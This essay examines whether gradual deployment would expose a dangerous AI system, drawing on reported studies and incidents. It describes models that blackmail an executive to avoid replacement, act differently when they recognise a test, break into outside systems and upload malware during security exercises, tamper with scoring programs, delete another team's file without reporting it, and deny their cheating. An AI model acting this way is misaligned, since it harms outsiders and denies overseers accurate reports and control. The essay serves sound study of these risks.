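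They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. An asteroid posed this kind of risk in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty. On this view, people should raise or lower their estimate of the risk from AI as they gather evidence about how AI systems behave.

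The argument that early uses will expose a dangerous system relies on three assumptions:

- A system's behaviour in small tasks predicts its behaviour in large ones.
- People notice its faults.
- Once people notice a fault, they withdraw the system or repair it.

### Does behaviour in small tasks predict behaviour in large ones?

Whether gradual use would expose a dangerous system in time depends on the fault. If a system misbehaves in 1 per cent of minor jobs, its chance of completing 1,000 of them without misbehaving is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record is excellent evidence that it doesn't have the fault. But a system that misbehaves only when the stakes are high will always have a clean record in minor jobs, so its record can't distinguish it from a safe one. Gradual use should therefore catch the paperclip robot easily but may never catch a deceptively aligned system.

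Small faults are sometimes an early sign of larger ones. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

A model that behaved well only in tests would have to recognise them. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro could pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for random guessing.

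Recognising a test may also change what a model does. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and could blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. A model's statements are an imperfect guide to what drives its behaviour, but the difference is large.

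Models can also mistake real use for a test. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 real systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the internet was real, its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

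Anthropic had not found misalignment this severe in its audits before release. Its researchers later examined the model's internals, as Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend, and found weak evidence that the model's written statements did not always match its internal state. Examining the internals helps, but it did not settle why the model acted as it did.

Anthropic then rebuilt the situation as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the result implies for the real world, and it says that how to build tests representative of real use is an open research problem.

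Repairs may not carry over to new situations either. *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026 by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model on cases similar to a test's fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test, but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked much better, and cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Good behaviour can therefore carry over to new situations, but a developer who looks only at the original test can't tell whether it has.

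Something similar happened after the blackmail experiment. Anthropic says it has completely removed the behaviour from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Later case studies on Anthropic's research blog found agents misbehaving in other ways, such as altering records and hiding a change to a program.

Large tasks may also involve many agents, and a trial of one agent may be a poor guide to how a group will behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94 per cent did if the teammate's work had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

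### Do people notice the faults?

Users notice many failures by AI agents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about them. About 79 per cent describe negligible or minor harm, and 121 complaints describe severe harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and an AI model sorted them. The largest category is overeagerness, which means agents doing more than their users wanted. Only 15 reports concern hidden backdoors (secret ways into a program). This may be because backdoors are rare, but users are also much less likely to notice a backdoor than a deleted file.

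Asking a model whether it has cheated is not a reliable way to find out. In July, AISI tested five leading models on computer security tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

Developers can miss faults in their own systems for months. On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police page, saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder. This is very close to the paperclip robot, since the model followed an instruction without the common sense to leave a murder inquiry alone. Anthropic didn't tell the police until 7 October, according to *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder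 website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Haiku 4.5 had been on sale for about nine months when it sent the tip, so earlier use had not led Anthropic to prevent this kind of mistake.

Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published a wider report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes models submitting a sensitive form on a real website, running commands on someone else's server and working around data access restrictions. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. The company says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact".

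One of the four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment took even longer to find. In January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a routine pre-release security test. Anthropic found out in August, months after releasing Opus 4.6. The test had exposed the behaviour, but nobody had read the record. Such cases are hard to find because there are so many records. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed the January incident, so it then searched about 481 million records of various kinds.

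Exposing a dangerous AI system in time may get harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let AISI and others monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they expected.

### Do people withdraw a faulty system?

Models in use differ greatly in how often they cheat. On 1 December, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of cheating that covers 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each model faces 25 scenarios, with five attempts at every variant. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent told to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using and did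 not report it.

In Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, the lowest rate. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, according to InternetUA. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios itself, so these figures don't show how often the models cheat in everyday work. It is too soon to know whether the results will lead customers to abandon the worst models.

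But customers may have good reasons to keep a model that cheats. Suppose an agent saves a programmer 30 minutes on each task but cheats on one task in five, and each case of cheating takes an hour to repair. The agent still saves an average of 18 minutes per task. The programmer can treat the cheating as a nuisance, whereas a robot that stole on one errand in five would land its owner in court. The programmer may also ignore the harm to other people, such as the team that lost its file.

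A company that withdraws a system may soon restore it, as happened with Grok. Epic's first sepsis tool stayed in use for years after researchers exposed its failings. Nobody can withdraw open-weight models, and InternetUA reports that models of this kind from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in Gray Swan's test.

People can also get used to a fault that has not yet hurt anyone. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in a study of the space shuttle Challenger. Early shuttle flights exposed a fault, as the argument predicts, when engineers found damage to the seals in the booster rockets. But each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, and NASA kept flying. In January 1986 a seal failed on Challenger and all seven astronauts died.

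A very low rate of cheating creates a different problem, because a trial may not reveal it. If a model cheats on 0.8 per cent of tasks and a company tries it on 50, the company has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no cheating. It may then trust the model with something important.

### Were these faults caught in time?

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that much of this evidence supports their view. Developers and testers found these faults, published them and acted on them while the harm was small. The false murder tip ended up marked as spam, so an ordinary defence downstream of the model limited the damage, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect such defences to do.

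AISI's response to its own incident also fits the argument. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs during AISI's tests. AISI published a report on 4 August and paused its riskiest security tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it resumed most of its work about eight weeks later, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests.

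*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations. Anthropic also added tests based on the incidents and gave METR wide access to investigate them. The lower rate of harmful behaviour in its newer models suggests that some of its fixes are working, although Anthropic's doubts about the simulation make this less certain.

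This is good evidence that companies can learn from small failures, but some of the discoveries depended on chance. Anthropic began searching for break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026). The harm could also have been greater. In one of the four incidents, an unreleased Anthropic model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped once it recognised that the accounts were real. When researchers reran the exercise from intermediate points, the model usually continued the attack.

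The break-ins also show that the argument, which is about organisations deciding how far to trust a product, leaves out what happens before release. Before releasing a model, developers need to know whether it can carry out a serious cyberattack, so they test it with its safeguards switched off. The model therefore attempts some of its most dangerous work before any customer has tried it on something minor. The same is true of a model that a company uses for its own AI research before releasing it.
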